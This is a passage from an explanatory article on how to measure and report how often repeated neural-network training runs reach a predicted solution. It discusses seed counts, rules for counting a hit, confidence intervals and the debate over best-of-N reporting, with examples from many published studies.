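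Two apparent groups can also arise by chance. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed results are from the closest distribution with a single peak. For 80 runs of a language model with half a billion parameters, the test gave strong evidence of more than one peak in the distribution of loss on multiple-choice questions. The researchers produced these runs by resetting the last layers of one trained model and continuing its training, so the results do not show how much 80 complete training runs would differ.

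Across runs, the distribution of loss on ordinary training text had only one peak, so keeping the run with the lowest training loss would not reliably have picked a network that could answer the questions.

With few seeds, researchers can discover that training runs fall into two groups but can't accurately estimate the share in each. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports that when a small language model was trained on a larger one's answers, some seeds collapsed to much worse performance. The paper reports every seed but states that three to six per method is too few to determine the collapse rate. If one of three seeds collapses, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the collapse rate is 6 to 79 per cent.

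### Deciding what counts as a hit

The researcher should fix the number of runs, the training procedure and the rule for counting a hit before seeing any results. Suppose 140 of the 200 runs clearly match the derived configuration, 45 clearly do not and 15 are close. A strict rule that counts the close runs as misses gives a hit rate of 70 per cent, with an upper limit of 76. A lenient rule that counts them as hits gives 77.5 per cent, with an upper limit of 83. A prediction of 80 per cent is rejected under the strict rule but not under the lenient one, so choosing the rule after seeing the results can change the outcome of the test.

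*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how easily researchers can read a language model's workings from its weights, follows this advice. Five of its eight seeds reached similar quality, and three were clearly worse. The researchers separated the runs by quality before calculating any measure of readability and listed the three they excluded. The order mattered because a collapsed model appears more readable, so choosing the most readable network could have meant choosing a failed one.

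In student–teacher experiments, the loss is usually enough to identify a hit. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* trained 50 students for each teacher and counted a hit when the final loss was below 10⁻¹⁸. Some runs of larger networks produced no results within the time limit, so the paper left them out and reported how many runs finished in each setting.

Readers can allow for missing runs if a paper reports how many runs started, finished and succeeded. If 45 of 50 runs finish and 35 succeed, the success rate among finished runs is 78 per cent. The rate across all 50 would be 70 per cent if the missing five were counted as failures and 80 per cent if they were counted as successes.

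Toy models of superposition are harder to classify because of their symmetries. Comparing WᵀW instead of W removes the effect of rotation. For six features, a program can then try all 720 orders of the features and count a run as a hit if every entry of WᵀW and every bias is within a fixed distance of the derived values. This rule could reject equally good networks, such as hexagons of other sizes, so the researcher should also report how many runs reach the lowest loss.

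Trying every order soon becomes impractical as networks grow. In student–teacher networks, the Hungarian algorithm can instead pair each student neuron with the teacher neuron it resembles. *Teacher Geometry* used this algorithm to compare starting weights with the teacher's, and the algorithm could also help classify the final weights.

Networks with equally low loss may work differently. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained 10,000 two-neuron networks to move from one state to another in a fixed time. Some settled near the target, others circled close to it, and others passed through it and then decayed towards zero.

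Turner and colleagues also trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks that involved timing or comparing signals. A program reduced each network's behaviour to a small graph of states and the transitions between them. The 400 networks trained on each task produced only a few different graphs, so the researchers could count how often each kind of solution occurred.

Part of a solution may recur even when the rest varies. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks in which one group of neurons stayed largely separate in most training runs, while the relations between the other groups varied between runs. A single hit rate for the whole configuration would not show this, so a researcher could report a separate rate for each predicted part.

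### Starting near the optimum and at random

Starting some runs near the derived optimum and others at random tests separately whether training stays there and whether it gets there.

| Runs started near the derived optimum | Runs started at random | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay there | Most reach it | Training usually finds the derived optimum |
| Stay there | Few or none reach it | The optimum is stable but hard to reach |
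| Leave for a lower loss | Most reach the lower loss | The derivation missed a better configuration |
| Leave for a lower loss | Some stop near the derived optimum | Those runs had not yet left a saddle |

Runs that start near the optimum need a little noise in their starting weights, because without it they would stay there even if it were a saddle point. Repeating the test with more noise shows roughly how far from the optimum a run can start and still return.

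Initializing networks near a derived configuration is also useful when random seeds all lead to the same solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) explains that networks trained on common neuroscience tasks can all reach effectively the same minimal solution. Trying more seeds may then reveal nothing new.

For a simple memory task, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) derives which solutions are best under different demands. Keeping the weights small favours a minimal solution, which ordinary training also tends to find. Keeping the neurons' activity low instead favours a solution that spreads the memory over many patterns of activity. Starting training at this second solution would show whether it is stable under the ordinary loss, even if no random seed leads there.

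### Predicting the hit rate

A theory of training can predict the hit rate before any runs. Holzmüller and Steinwart did something close to this. They calculated how fast the chance of a useful kink falls as width increases, then checked the calculation with thousands of simulations.

The two-neuron networks in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* show how such a prediction can fail. The researchers first studied a simplified problem with no biases, unlimited data and output weights that instantly take their best values. When the teacher's two output weights have the same sign, this problem has no local minima, so every run should succeed.

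With a finite dataset and ordinary training, many runs stalled. The success rate was slightly lower than for teachers whose output weights have opposite signs, even though the simplified problem does have local minima for those teachers.

Many stalled runs had a neuron whose kink had moved beyond all the data points. Such a neuron is either dead or linear across the whole dataset, and training may be unable to bring the kink back. A kink cannot move beyond all the data when the data is unlimited and normally distributed, because some points lie beyond any position the kink could take.

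That explanation led to another prediction: if the output weights learned faster and the biases more slowly, a neuron would have time to adopt the right sign before its kink moved outside the data. The hit rate rose when the researchers made this change and fell when they made the biases faster instead. These results support the explanation much better than more runs with the original settings would have.

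Predicting the hit rate by counting minima is harder. The same paper cites a calculation that compares the number of families of global minima with the number of families of other critical points created by symmetry. The families of global minima outnumber the others once the student has about 1.5 times as many neurons as the teacher. But students twice as wide as their teachers still rarely match some difficult teachers, so this count alone does not determine the hit rate.

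A theory can also predict that all runs will agree. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (2026) derives conditions under which a large region contains no competing local minima, and compares its predictions with gradient descent from 50 random starts on the same data. If all 50 runs in such a test agree, the Wilson interval for the hit rate is 93 to 100 per cent. That interval applies only to the dataset the runs shared.

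### Testing whether stalled runs recover

Researchers can change the number of steps, the step size, the spread of starting weights or the width to find out what causes stalled runs. They should rerun every seed under each setting, because rerunning only the failures cannot show the hit rate for that setting.

For example, *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports an experiment on networks that learn to grow a picture from a single cell by updating a grid of cells. Two seeds failed to produce a flower. The researchers retrained both at two smaller step sizes, and all four new runs succeeded. These seeds can therefore succeed with smaller steps, but the seeds that had succeeded before might now fail. Even if each run had only a 70 per cent chance of success at the smaller step sizes, four independent runs would all succeed 24 per cent of the time.

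The researchers also replayed one failed run and found that the network had worked earlier in training. A snapshot from step 1,053 produced living cells in a long test, but with the final weights the picture died out within 47 updates. A researcher who chose the best snapshot could count this run as a hit, so the rule has to define a hit either by the final weights or by the weights at any point in training.

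Inan and colleagues tested their training methods on simple functions whose minima they knew. They restarted each method many times and recorded which minima it reached. Doing the same with a toy network would show whether a new training procedure raises the hit rate or only makes successful runs faster.

### How machine learning came to report seeds

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards, faced a similar problem in the 2010s. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings. They split the runs into two groups of five, whose averages differed so much that they looked as if they came from two different algorithms. They also criticised researchers who reported only their best few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that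 every paper they reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, argued that a best score shows that one network once did well, which no number of worse replications can refute. The best score also improves with the number of runs, so they proposed reporting the expected best score for a stated number of runs.

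In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) recommended plotting this expected best score for every number of trials up to the number run. In one comparison, a simple text classifier did better than a neural network with fewer than ten trials but worse with more.

The same plot would be informative for a toy model, because a steeply falling curve shows that many single runs fail. If half of all runs of the two-feature network stall at p = 0.1, the expected lowest loss falls from 0.0171 for one run to 0.0102 for the best of two and 0.0042 for the best of five.

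Researchers disagreed about how to estimate the curve. The original method treats n results as random draws from the completed runs, with repeats allowed, so it can miss the best run. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this method underestimates the expected best score on average. They also found that, for the best of 20 results, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 70 per cent of the time. Their alternative method draws without repeats, which removes the bias.

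In reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the alternative varies more from one experiment to the next and more often ranks the worse model higher. When n equals the number of completed runs, the alternative returns the best result, which is what best-of-N reporting publishes. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provided exact confidence bands for such curves.

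Toy-model researchers can avoid most of this dispute by estimating the hit rate first. If it is between 63 and 76 per cent, three runs have a 95 to 99 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends several ways to judge algorithms from the three to ten runs that were then usual: intervals, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. The interquartile mean is a poor choice for toy models with two groups of outcomes. If 20 per cent of runs stall, they all fall in the worst quarter, which the interquartile mean leaves out. A plot of the whole distribution would show the stalled runs.

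Advice has changed more than practice in some fields. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against concluding from a few runs that variation is low, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a single lucky seed is not evidence. But *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that the most common number of repetitions in studies of software fault prediction was one. Only 32 of the 83 studies with some form of repetition reported how much the results varied.

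### Costs and uses of the best run

Measuring a hit rate takes little computing time for small networks. The experiments in *Teacher Geometry* took about 2,000 hours for about 100,000 runs, or a little over a minute per run.

Language models cost much more to train than toy networks, so even careful studies use few seeds and leave wide uncertainty. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), five of nine seeds produced a usable model. The paper concludes that training succeeds about half the time, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval is 27 to 81 per cent. The four failed runs had no common cause, so a researcher who examined only one would have misunderstood the others.

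Showing only the lowest-loss runs is reasonable when the theory makes no prediction about how often training finds them. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) concerns the weights that an ideal Bayesian sampler would produce from any starting point. The researchers also trained networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. For one type of network, the losses formed two clusters, and the main results include only the lower one. The researchers selected runs by loss, without considering how well they agreed with the theory. They also plotted the loss of every run during training, so readers can see how many they excluded.

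The best run also matters to developers who train several networks and use only the best. Bajgar and colleagues considered this the only sound reason to prefer the best run to an average. A paper that reports the best run for this reason also has to report the number of runs, because a developer who trains three networks cannot expect to do as well as one who trains 100.
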